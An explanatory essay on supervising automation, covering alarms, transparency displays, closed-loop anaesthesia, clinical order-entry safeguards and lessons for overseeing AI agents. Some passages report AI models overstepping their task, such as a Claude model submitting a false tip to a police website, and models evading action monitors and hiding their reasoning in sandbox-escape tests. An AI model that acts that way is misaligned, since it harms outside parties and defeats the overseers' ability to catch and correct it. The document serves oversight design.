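A predictive alert warns that a reading is heading toward an alarm limit before it gets there. In the infusion example, suppose the patient's blood pressure falls by 10 points every 20 seconds and the ordinary alarm sounds after a drop of 30. An alert that responds to the first 10 points would reach the nurse at 20 seconds instead of 60. Under the earlier assumptions about the nurse's speed, the extra 40 seconds would cut the chance of responding too late from 12% to about 5%. But healthy variation can also move blood pressure by 10 points, so this alert would often sound when nothing is wrong.

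Other systems try to predict whether the operator will fail, so that help can arrive before the failure. The Bayesian network of Amazu and colleagues classified 89.5% of runs correctly from the plant's logs, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted success. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.8% accuracy with a different method. These figures are less useful to a plant than they look. The Bayesian network relied on totals, such as the number of alarms in the whole scenario, that nobody knows until the scenario is over.

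Real failures are also rarer than failures in the experiment, where 28% of runs went wrong. The network flagged about 78% of the failed runs and 6% of the successful ones. If operators failed in 1% of upsets, then out of 1,000 upsets it would flag 8 of the 10 failures along with 58 successes, so only about one warning in eight would be genuine. Adding these warnings to a control room's existing alarms could make an alarm flood worse.

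### Out of the loop

A supervisor responding to an alarm may not have been following the automated process, and so may lack what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm gets no such preparation.

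In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem in a navigation task that an expert system could do for the participants. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them, since people remember less of what they only observe.

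Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is a related problem that can appear while the machine is still running. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

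In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how these effects change with the degree of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which the infusion AI does.

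Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it under much more realistic conditions in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the model predicted. The predicted changes in workload did not appear, and crews did not handle failures worse at higher degrees of automation.

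The rise in awareness directly challenges the model. The lack of an effect on failures is weaker evidence, because an experiment can miss a real effect, especially with few participants, and licensed crews are hard to recruit. Still, there are good reasons crews might avoid the trade-off. They train for years, work from written procedures and check one another, and automation that takes over routine steps may free them to follow the whole plant.

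Which of the two findings to rely on depends on who is supervising. A software developer who watches an AI agent alone, with no licence and no procedure for its failures, has little in common with a nuclear crew, so the pessimistic finding is the safer assumption. A hospital that wants to rely on the crews' finding would have to provide similar training and teamwork.

### When showing the automation helps

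Jamieson and Skraaning also tested whether better displays could keep operators informed. The displays follow the principle of automation transparency, which is that operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, goals, actions and effects. Some engineers use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for automation that works so smoothly that the user never notices it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, describe Boeing's MCAS software as invisible in this way. Correspondence between the developers and the regulator shows that this was deliberate.

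Invisible automation is dangerous partly because it can hide a fault by compensating for it. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among the ways automation fails even when every part works as designed. Suppose the infusion patient starts to bleed. Bleeding lowers the patient's blood pressure, so the AI reduces the dose of the pressure-lowering drug, and the pressure stays normal. The alarm stays silent until the AI has cut the drug to zero and can no longer compensate. A nurse who could see the infusion rate falling would have an early sign of trouble that the blood-pressure reading hides.

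*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on such displays, again with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the automation of individual components, such as a controller that regulates a valve or an interlock that prevents an unsafe combination of settings. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not reappear.

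The third experiment is the closest to supervising an AI agent, and its result is a reason to doubt that an activity panel will keep a supervisor informed. It does not show why the displays failed to help. One plausible reason is that a procedure is a sequence of choices, which the operator has to follow on a separate screen while also watching the plant. A component's state, by contrast, can be shown beside the component on a diagram of the plant, where the operator is already looking.

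Research on displays for more independent machines has not settled whether showing supervisors more information helps them. The best-known framework, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, came from US military research. Under this framework, a display shows the agent's goal and current action, then its reasoning, then the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the studies that tested the framework and found that showing more sometimes improved performance and sometimes did not. Of the five studies they examined for situation awareness, one found small gains, one found none and three reported no findings on it. The studies also applied the framework inconsistently, so it is hard to tell whether poor results came from the framework itself or from a particular screen design.

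### AI advice in the control room

A display can also recommend what to do. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had AI advice, using the same formaldehyde simulator. Most participants were again students. The AI system identified the fault, explained its possible consequences and gave a short list of actions with exact settings, such as a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

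People with the AI advice responded faster and performed better overall in the first two scenarios, but not in the third, which had a flood of alarms. They reported less frustration, though their total workload score was about the same. They scored lower on situation awareness when questioned during the scenarios. The groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, so a company that relied only on operators' self-ratings would have missed this lower awareness.

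Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI's advice and so learned less about the plant than those who worked through the full procedure. Eye-tracking data that Abbas and colleagues collected, apparently in the same trial, partly support this. During critical alarms, people with AI support looked more at its suggestion and less at the procedure. Yet within that group, those who followed the suggestions more closely tended to score higher on the live questions. If over-reliance alone explained the drop, they would have tended to score lower, so the cause remains unclear.

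The 2024 paper by Amazu and colleagues describes participants who tried to follow both the AI system and the procedures, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Several did not notice the AI's suggestion right away, so it needed its own alert. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

These papers draw on one experimental programme, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The faults in all three scenarios were in the plant, not in the AI system. The trials show that advice can speed up the response to a plant fault while leaving people less able to answer questions about it. They did not measure how people would cope if the advice were wrong, which is when the lost awareness would matter most.

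### What to show the supervisor of an AI agent

The research on transparency suggests that the supervisor of an AI agent needs to see four things. The table lists them for the infusion AI and for a software agent about to delete a database.

| Item | Infusion AI | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The target blood pressure and who set it | The task and the limits that the user gave it |
| Next action | The old rate, the new rate and when the change starts | The exact command and the database it will affect |
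| Effect | The expected pressure beside the measured one | How many records will go, and whether a tested backup exists |
| Uncertainty | Poor sensor signals or readings that disagree | Unchecked assumptions, such as that this is a test copy |

As with the infusion AI and the refinery's valve, the supervisor should be able to check this information against an independent source. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy will report that it is deleting a test copy, but a direct query to the database server can reveal the mistake.

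Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors who read it can catch a mistaken assumption before the model acts on it. But this reasoning is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

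The institute concluded that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning. It told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitoring system watched only their actions. Recent models got past that monitor more often than earlier ones. Worrying reasoning is therefore a good reason to intervene, but harmless-looking reasoning is a poor reason to let a dangerous action through.

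A supervisor can't read everything that many agents do, so they will depend on alarms. If one person supervises 20 agents that each take an action every 10 seconds, the agents take 1,200 actions in ten minutes. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of safe actions would raise about 12 false alarms in that time, which would count as a flood in a chemical plant. To stay within EEMUA's limit for steady running, the detector could flag no more than one action in 1,200, counting both false and real alarms. As in a refinery, the supervisor therefore needs a small set of alarms for actions with serious effects, each with a response that they know how to carry out.

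An agent's mistake may also set off no alarm. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed several such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to an October report in Fortune, it took about two months for anyone to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal.

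A chemical plant has sensors on the equipment that a fault would damage, but here the tip affected an outside organisation, whose staff had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. An alarm would have to respond to the type of action, such as an agent submitting any form to a website outside the company, because nothing inside the company changes when the tip arrives. The alarm would also have to go to a named person with authority to contact the police and withdraw the tip. After the incidents, Anthropic set an operating limit by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

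## Anaesthesia: supervising a machine that acts continuously

Alarms on selected actions help when an AI agent occasionally does something serious, such as submitting a form to the police. They help less when a machine makes thousands of small changes, none of which matters much on its own. Anaesthetists face this problem with systems that give propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious. These systems use closed-loop control, meaning they continuously measure the drug's effect and automatically adjust the dose every few seconds.

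*Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia* (Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues, 2020) dates the first experiments with this idea to the mid-1950s or earlier. GE's anaesthesia machines have controlled anaesthetic gas in this way in Europe since 2010, but US regulators approved the feature only in 2022, according to *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, a blog post by anaesthetists. In Japan, companies began promoting automated anaesthesia systems in 2023.

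### Approving a target instead of each dose

One sedation system described by Zaouter and colleagues checks the patient's brain activity every 5 seconds, or 1,440 times in a two-hour operation. Each check can change the dose. An anaesthetist who spent ten seconds approving each change would need up to four hours, and every dose would be out of date by the time it reached the patient.

A single change is also hard to judge. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's dosing advice with what anaesthesiologists had done in 1,008 past operations. For propofol, the system and the anaesthesiologists agreed 91% of the time on adjusting the dose, but only 69% on the direction of the change. Nobody assessed which was right, so the disagreements can't be counted as AI errors. But they suggest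 that a supervisor would often question an acceptable dose change.

The anaesthetist therefore approves something broader than each dose change. With an ordinary pump, the anaesthetist approves an infusion rate. With target-controlled infusion, they approve a drug concentration, and software calculates the rate from a model of how the body handles the drug, without measuring the actual concentration. With a closed-loop propofol system, they approve a target effect on the brain and limits on how much drug the system may use to achieve it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the anaesthetist consents to the target at level 5, and the machine then makes each dose change at level 7 or above.

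### How the loop works

The ACTIVA system is a typical example. *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 139 patients in Italy. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that falls as anaesthesia deepens. The anaesthetist sets a target of 50, and readings between 40 and 60 count as adequate.

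The controller subtracts the target from the reading to get the error, *e*. A reading of 60 gives an error of 10, which means that the patient is too lightly anaesthetised and needs more drug. ACTIVA sets the dose with a standard type of controller whose output *u* has three parts:

*u* = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

The first part responds to the current error. The second grows while an error persists, so a patient who needs more propofol than average eventually gets it. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. The constants *K*₁ to *K*₃ set how strongly each part affects the dose.

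ACTIVA also gives remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. No monitor reliably measures pain relief during anaesthesia, so the system ties the remifentanil rate to the propofol rate, and the anaesthetist decides whether to change the ratio between them.

Before a dose reaches the patient, a well-designed system checks that the dose is within limits and that the reading behind it is credible. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* points out that clinical staff may recognise a faulty reading and ignore it, whereas a controller will act on it. If interference pushes the index up to 80 while the patient is deeply unconscious, a controller that doesn't check the reading will give more propofol.

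If the readings are unusable or the dose has reached a limit, the system should alert the anaesthetist, who can change the target or take over the pump by hand. The system needs a fallback mode until the anaesthetist acts.

ACTIVA kept the index between 40 and 60 for a median of 79% of the main phase of anaesthesia. Patients were too deeply anaesthetised for a median of 16% of that phase, or about 17 minutes if it lasted 105 minutes. No severe adverse events occurred. However, the patients were having planned plastic surgery, and Schiavo and colleagues note that the results may not apply to a more varied group.

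### Limits that call for a decision

A limit on the pump's rate would stop sudden overdoses but not a slow build-up of drug. The system in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia* (van Heusden, West and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses a model to predict the concentration of propofol at its site of action in the brain, and keeps the predicted concentration between 1.5 and 8 milligrams per litre. If it reaches either limit, the patient is responding very differently from the average, and the anaesthetist makes a clinical decision.

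Two of their 45 cases show why that decision cannot be left to a limit alone. One patient reacted to the insertion of a breathing device, and the controller raised the predicted propofol concentration to 8. The upper limit would protect such a patient from an overdose. Another patient cleared propofol unusually slowly. The predicted concentration fell to the lower limit of 1.5 while the brain reading stayed below 40, which meant the patient was still too deeply anaesthetised. The limit was preventing a further cut in the dose, so the team lowered the limit to 1.

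Limits can also disrupt the controller, a problem engineers call windup. Suppose the reading stays 10 points above the target for five minutes while the pump is at its maximum. The controller's running sum of errors keeps growing, although the pump cannot deliver any more. If the reading then falls to 10 points below the target and stays there, the sum takes another five minutes to return to its old value, and the controller may keep giving too much drug during that time.

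The usual remedy is to correct the running sum whenever the controller's calculated dose differs from the dose the limit allows. Van Heusden and colleagues simulated this method and two others on a patient who had been at the lower limit for a long time when surgery became more stimulating. The usual remedy and one alternative raised the dose promptly. The third method, which had the best theoretical guarantee of stability, did not respond enough. Designers therefore need to test how a system responds after being held at a limit, as well as whether it stays within that limit.

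The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the dose, on how fast it changes and on the total delivered over time. The total should include drug that the patient has received but not yet responded to, because a controller that measures only the present effect can keep adding drug while earlier doses are still taking effect.

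### When neither stopping nor continuing is safe

Van Heusden and colleagues describe a typical case in which surgery began after 14 minutes, and the electrical tool that seals blood vessels drowned out the brain signal. The propofol syringe ran out at 27 minutes. The researchers expect temporary hardware failures like these in most operations, so the fallback mode is part of ordinary use.

ACTIVA stops both drugs after the surgeon has closed the skin, because the patient should then wake up. If the machine malfunctions halfway through the operation, stopping the drugs could leave the patient conscious during surgery. Continuing to give them without a reading is also risky, because too much anaesthetic can stop a patient's breathing and cause the circulation to collapse, according to *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia*.

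An invented example shows how the choice of fallback affects the time available. Suppose the signal fails when the predicted concentration is 3 milligrams per litre, and that the concentration would halve every five minutes if the pump stopped. Just before the failure, the controller had briefly tripled the infusion rate in response to a painful moment in the surgery. If the pump kept running at that rate, the concentration would rise toward 9. With the limits of 1.5 and 8, the simplest model of a drug in the body gives these results:

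| Fallback | Predicted concentration | Time until a limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | Falls toward 0 | 5 minutes |
| Keep the last rate | Rises toward 9 | 13 minutes |
| Use the patient's usual rate | Stays at 3 | Not reached |

Whether keeping the last rate is safe depends on what the controller was doing when it failed. The patient's usual rate is the best of the three here. It gives the anaesthetist more time, but one is still needed because the rate cannot respond if the surgery becomes more painful or the patient loses blood. A rate based on the average patient would be worse, because it would gradually overdose someone like the patient who cleared propofol slowly.

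In a similar example from FDA guidance, a device with a disconnected sensor can notify the user and continue delivering the drug at a preset level. The guidance does not prescribe this for every device, because the safest choice depends on the patients, the setting and how staff work. A device may also be able to switch to a backup sensor, which keeps the loop running but only helps if the original problem has not affected the backup too.

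The guidance also states that a device in fallback mode should not make it harder for the user to take over. It should show why it switched modes, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. When the user restarts automatic control, the device should prompt them to enter any drugs they gave by hand. Otherwise, its record of the total dose would be too low and its limits would no longer protect the patient.

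If a fallback relies on a person, FDA expects the manufacturer to consider that person's reaction time and verify that users can perform the task. If the instructions tell users to recognise an emerging danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. These recommendations are not legally binding, but they apply the same principle that nuclear regulators apply to manual actions.

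### Control of depth is not evidence of rescue

Closed-loop systems control the depth of anaesthesia well. *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, a meta-analysis in the British Journal of Anaesthesia, combined 17 trials with 1,898 patients (summarised in Eichhorn, 2026). Automated control kept the brain index within 10 points of its target for 17.6% longer than manual dosing did. Patients also spent 17.2% less time too deeply anaesthetised (Medical Dialogues, *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*). They did not spend more time too lightly anaesthetised, and the breathing tube came out sooner.

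The main outcome in these trials was the same index that the controllers use to set the dose. If the index was wrong for a patient, the controller could hold the wrong depth of anaesthesia and the result would still count as a success. The earlier removal of the breathing tube is some reassurance because it does not depend on the index. None of these outcomes measures whether an anaesthetist can detect a failing controller and rescue the patient. The results support using automatic control with an anaesthetist present, but they do not show how much the anaesthetist adds to safety.

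*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a trial of a system that also controls a muscle relaxant, likewise compared how well the system and anaesthesiologists kept the patient in range. The system was non-inferior for sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

Usability tests come closer to answering the question. In *Usability Evaluation of a Duel Closed-Loop Anesthesia System*, Ansermino, West and colleagues briefly introduced 15 clinicians to a system that controls propofol and remifentanil, then asked them to perform 18 safety-critical tasks. More than 90% completed each of 17 tasks without help, but 23% needed help with the other, identifying an infusion rate.

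That exception is worrying because the infusion rate may be the only visible sign that a controller is compensating for a patient's decline, as in the earlier example where the infusion AI hid bleeding. The FDA warns of this danger and asks for displays of current and past doses. Ansermino and colleagues told their participants which tasks to perform, so the test did not show whether anyone would have looked at the rate unprompted. They reported no times for detecting a fault or taking over.

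Such measurements seem to be missing for closed-loop anaesthesia in general. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, measured how well 20 anaesthetists monitored a simulated patient, but the automation in their experiment only kept records. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* observes that developers have also largely overlooked how anaesthetists switch between automatic and manual modes, which is when a takeover happens.

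An older simulator study, *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, tested people who were caring for the simulated patient themselves, without a controller. Only 40% correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction, and 63% fixed on a wrong idea or failed to revise a plan when the evidence contradicted it. Participants who gathered more information during the allergic reaction diagnosed it correctly more often. There is no good reason to assume that someone who had been watching a controller would do better, although automation might leave them more time to gather information. Only an experiment with a failing controller could show whether they would.

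### Two controllers, one patient

Automatic controllers can each work as designed and still harm a patient when used together. Propofol widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. Fluid given to restore blood pressure dilutes the propofol and lightens the anaesthesia. If separate controllers manage the two treatments, each controller's corrections disturb what the other is trying to keep stable.

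*Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices* (Jafari Ozoumchelooei, 2026) tested this combination on simulated patients who needed fluid to raise their blood pressure. Each controller had a fast and a slow version. The table shows the share of simulated patients who had each problem. The last column also counts breaches of limits on the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels.

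| Fluid controller | Propofol controller | Blood pressure too low | Anaesthesia too light | Any limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2% | 0% | 18% |
| Fast | Slow | 0% | 23% | 40% |
| Slow | Fast | 59% | 0% | 66% |
| Slow | Slow | 19% | 0% | 34% |

Pairing a fast propofol controller with a slow fluid controller worked worst, because the propofol lowered the blood pressure before the fluid could restore it. Making both slow was not a good solution either, since that pair broke a limit almost as often as a fast fluid controller with a slow propofol controller.

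The targets could also conflict. In 14% of the simulated patients, no steady state met both targets without breaking a physiological limit. An anaesthetist who approved each target separately could therefore approve a combination that could not be achieved safely.

The controllers also used more fluid and propofol when they ran together than when each ran alone, with median increases of at least 20% for fluid and at least 75% for propofol. Two controllers working against each other may therefore keep their readings near the targets while their doses climb, which a supervisor can watch for. The simulation has not been clinically validated, and its controllers were built for the analysis, not for patients, so its percentages are not estimates of risk in a real operating theatre. They do support the FDA's advice to study how control loops interact before using them together.

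### One supervisor, several operations

If automation reduces the work in each operating theatre, a hospital may ask one anaesthetist to supervise several theatres. Many US hospitals already do this without closed-loop systems, with one physician anaesthesiologist directing nurse anaesthetists or trainees in up to four operations at once.

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) compared outcomes in 578,815 patients who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

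| Operations covered | Deaths or major complications | Odds compared with the first row (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The first and last rows differ by about 7 harmed patients per 1,000. This is a small difference in risk for any one patient, but it means many more people harmed in a health system that performs millions of operations.

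The study was observational, so it cannot show that wider coverage caused the harm. Burns and colleagues matched patients on their health, their operation and their hospital, but hospital records don't capture everything that affects how each operation is staffed. The true effect of wider coverage would be smaller than estimated if managers used it on days when the whole hospital was short of staff, and larger if they reserved it for patients who looked likely to do well. The outcome also includes infections and other complications that a supervising anaesthesiologist may have little power to prevent.

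The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* explains that another anaesthesia clinician is in the room throughout every operation, so patients were still attended when the anaesthesiologist was elsewhere. The study therefore concerns the loss of a second, more senior person. It provides little evidence about replacing the clinician in the room with a controller, which would remove the person most likely to notice a fault first.

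One likely way for wide coverage to cause harm is that two patients need the same anaesthesiologist at once. *Influence of supervision ratios by anesthesiologists on first-case starts and critical portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from one hospital to find the periods when an anaesthesiologist had to be present. Even with one anaesthesiologist for every two theatres, supervision would have had a gap on 35% of days. Most gaps came before 8 am, because the first operations of the day all start at about the same time.

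The timing of demands on the anaesthesiologist matters more than the average workload. Suppose each theatre needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two theatres, both need the anaesthesiologist at once 1% of the time, and with four, at least two do about 5% of the time. If each theatre needs the anaesthesiologist half the time while the day's first patients go to sleep, those figures rise to 25% and 69%. Staggering the start times, as Epstein and Dexter suggest, can therefore reduce gaps in supervision without extra staff.

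### AI that acts continuously

Many AI systems could act continuously, like a propofol controller. For example, an agent might change thousands of prices in an online shop throughout the day. Nobody could approve each price, so the manager would approve a target, such as selling the current stock by the end of the month. The limits could include a minimum price for each product and a cap on the total discount given in a day. The cap matters because many small discounts can add up to a large loss, even if no price falls below its minimum.

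The agent also needs a signal check. If it follows competitors' prices and the data feed fails, it may read a missing price as zero and cut its own price to the minimum. When the check detects the failure, the prices from before it are a better fallback than closing the shop, which would lose every sale, or keeping the latest prices, which could preserve the error. The earlier prices must still be recent enough to cover the shop's costs. The manager who takes over needs to see which prices changed, when, and how many customers have already ordered at them.

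A second agent that buys advertising could interact badly with the pricing agent. When sales fall, the advertising agent buys more advertisements. The pricing agent raises prices in response to the extra demand, sales fall again, and the advertising agent spends still more. Sales could stay close to target throughout, so the manager would see the problem only in the advertising bill, just as the anaesthetist would have to look at the doses.

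The comparison is limited because a propofol controller can change only the drug rates, and doctors know a good deal about what propofol does. An agent with access to email, payments and the shop's database could cause harm in ways that no price limit covers, so the manager must also restrict which tools it can use. Even for medicine, the FDA makes no specific recommendations in its guidance on the machine-learning aspects of a device, and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

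Staffing is also harder to plan for agents than for operating theatres. A hospital can predict that its supervisors will be busiest first thing in the morning and can stagger operations, but if 20 agents depend on the same data feed, its failure will send them all into fallback mode at once. One supervisor may be enough on an ordinary day, but the fallback must then stay safe until that person has reached all 20 agents.

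## Clinical order entry: pauses, warnings and blocks before an order goes through

Doctors in many hospitals prescribe drugs and request tests through a computerised order-entry system. Each order is a separate decision, so the software can hold it briefly before it takes effect, whereas an anaesthetist can't approve every change in a propofol dose. Researchers have tested several ways of interrupting orders in randomised trials with thousands of clinicians, so there is unusually good evidence on how many errors an interruption prevents and what drawbacks it has.

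A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can override. A hard stop blocks the order, and the clinician can't override it alone. Penn Medicine also describes a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician uses a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needs it.

### Warnings that clinicians override

Clinicians override most soft stops. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. The rate was nearly the same, 98.5%, for alerts about life-threatening reactions. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% for drug interaction warnings and lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the reasons.

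Many of these overrides are probably correct. Opioids set off 59% of the allergy alerts, and the most common reactions in the overridden alerts were itching, rash and nausea, which a patient in severe pain may reasonably accept. But the patients in that count averaged 11 alerts each, so clinicians dismiss many warnings that are safe to ignore for every one that could save a life.

Clinicians respond better to an alert that fits the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Nearly all the overrides were for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. The override rate was 60% for those patients and about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians apparently treated earlier use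 as evidence that the drug was safe, although a patient who has taken it before can still have a bleed later.

The force of the warning matters too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54%, but reminders stopped only 1%, which is almost no protection. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level alone may not fully explain the gap.

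### Counting orders for the wrong patient

An override rate doesn't show how many errors a warning prevented, because some of the orders clinicians abandon were correct. Orders for the wrong patient are easier to count. A clinician may pick the wrong name from a list, or open a second patient's record during an interruption and then enter the first patient's order there.

The retract-and-reorder measure identifies likely wrong-patient orders in hospital records. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, it counts cases in which a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes and then, within the next 10 minutes, places it for a different patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals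 placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Earlier estimates based on voluntary reports were about nine a year in an average hospital.

The other 24% of events are false positives, such as when a doctor changes their mind about a drug for one patient and then happens to order it for another. Counting these events tends to make a safeguard look less effective than it is. If a safeguard cuts the total number of events by 41% but has no effect on the false positives, it has cut the real errors by about 54%.

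A more serious limitation is that the measure detects only mistakes that the clinician noticed within 10 minutes, which are mostly near misses. It misses an order that nobody questions until the patient has taken the drug, so researchers who rely on the measure in a trial have to assume that a safeguard reduces unnoticed errors in roughly the same proportion as noticed ones.

### A click, a pause and a few typed characters

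Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm them. A second group couldn't reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. A control group had neither check.

The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 41% (about 29% to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the advantage of typing. Typing took an extra 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).

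Green and colleagues tested a forced pause in 2015. In five New York emergency departments, prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Clinician reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Two years later, the rate was still about a quarter below its original level, so prescribers had not simply learned to wait out the pause without looking.

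The pause took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it averted. It reduced errors by 0.6 per 1,000 orders, or one in about 1,700, so the 1.5 hours works out to 3.2 seconds per order. Most prescribers therefore spent a little longer than the minimum. The total was 2.1 minutes per shift, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the averted errors would have hurt someone.

Other safeguards, such as displaying the patient's photograph, add no time to an order. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record showed a photograph. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event when there was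 a photograph.

| Safeguard | What the clinician has to do | Effect on wrong-patient orders | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity alert | Click once | 16% lower odds | Randomised trial |
| Forced pause | Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | 30% lower rate | Before and after |
| Re-entry | Type initials, gender and age | 41% lower odds | Randomised trial |
| Photograph | Nothing extra | 40% lower odds | Observational |
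| One open record | Close one record before opening another | No clear difference | Randomised trial |

The evidence for the photograph is weaker than for re-entry, although the photograph appears to offer the best trade-off between benefit and burden in the table. Patients who have a photograph on file may differ from those who don't. For instance, an emergency patient who arrives unconscious may have no photograph and may be treated by a doctor who is in a hurry.

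The last row concerns a rule that software should let clinicians open only one record at a time, so that they don't confuse two. A US federal safety guide recommended this in 2016. Adelman and colleagues (2019) compared a limit of one record with a limit of four in a randomised trial and found no clear difference in errors. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that the guide has since dropped the rule. Clinicians had also found risky ways around it, such as borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth.

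### Why typing works better than clicking

A clinician who sees the same confirmation box dozens of times a day can learn to dismiss it without reading it. Typing a patient's initials and age requires them to recall whom they meant to treat, which gives them a chance to notice if the record on the screen doesn't match.

The emergency department described in the 2016 article added a similar re-entry step and recorded 35% fewer near misses over eight weeks. Doctors and residents told the project team that the box made them realise, before they typed anything, that they had the wrong patient. Prescribers in Green's study also backed out of about one ordering session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient.

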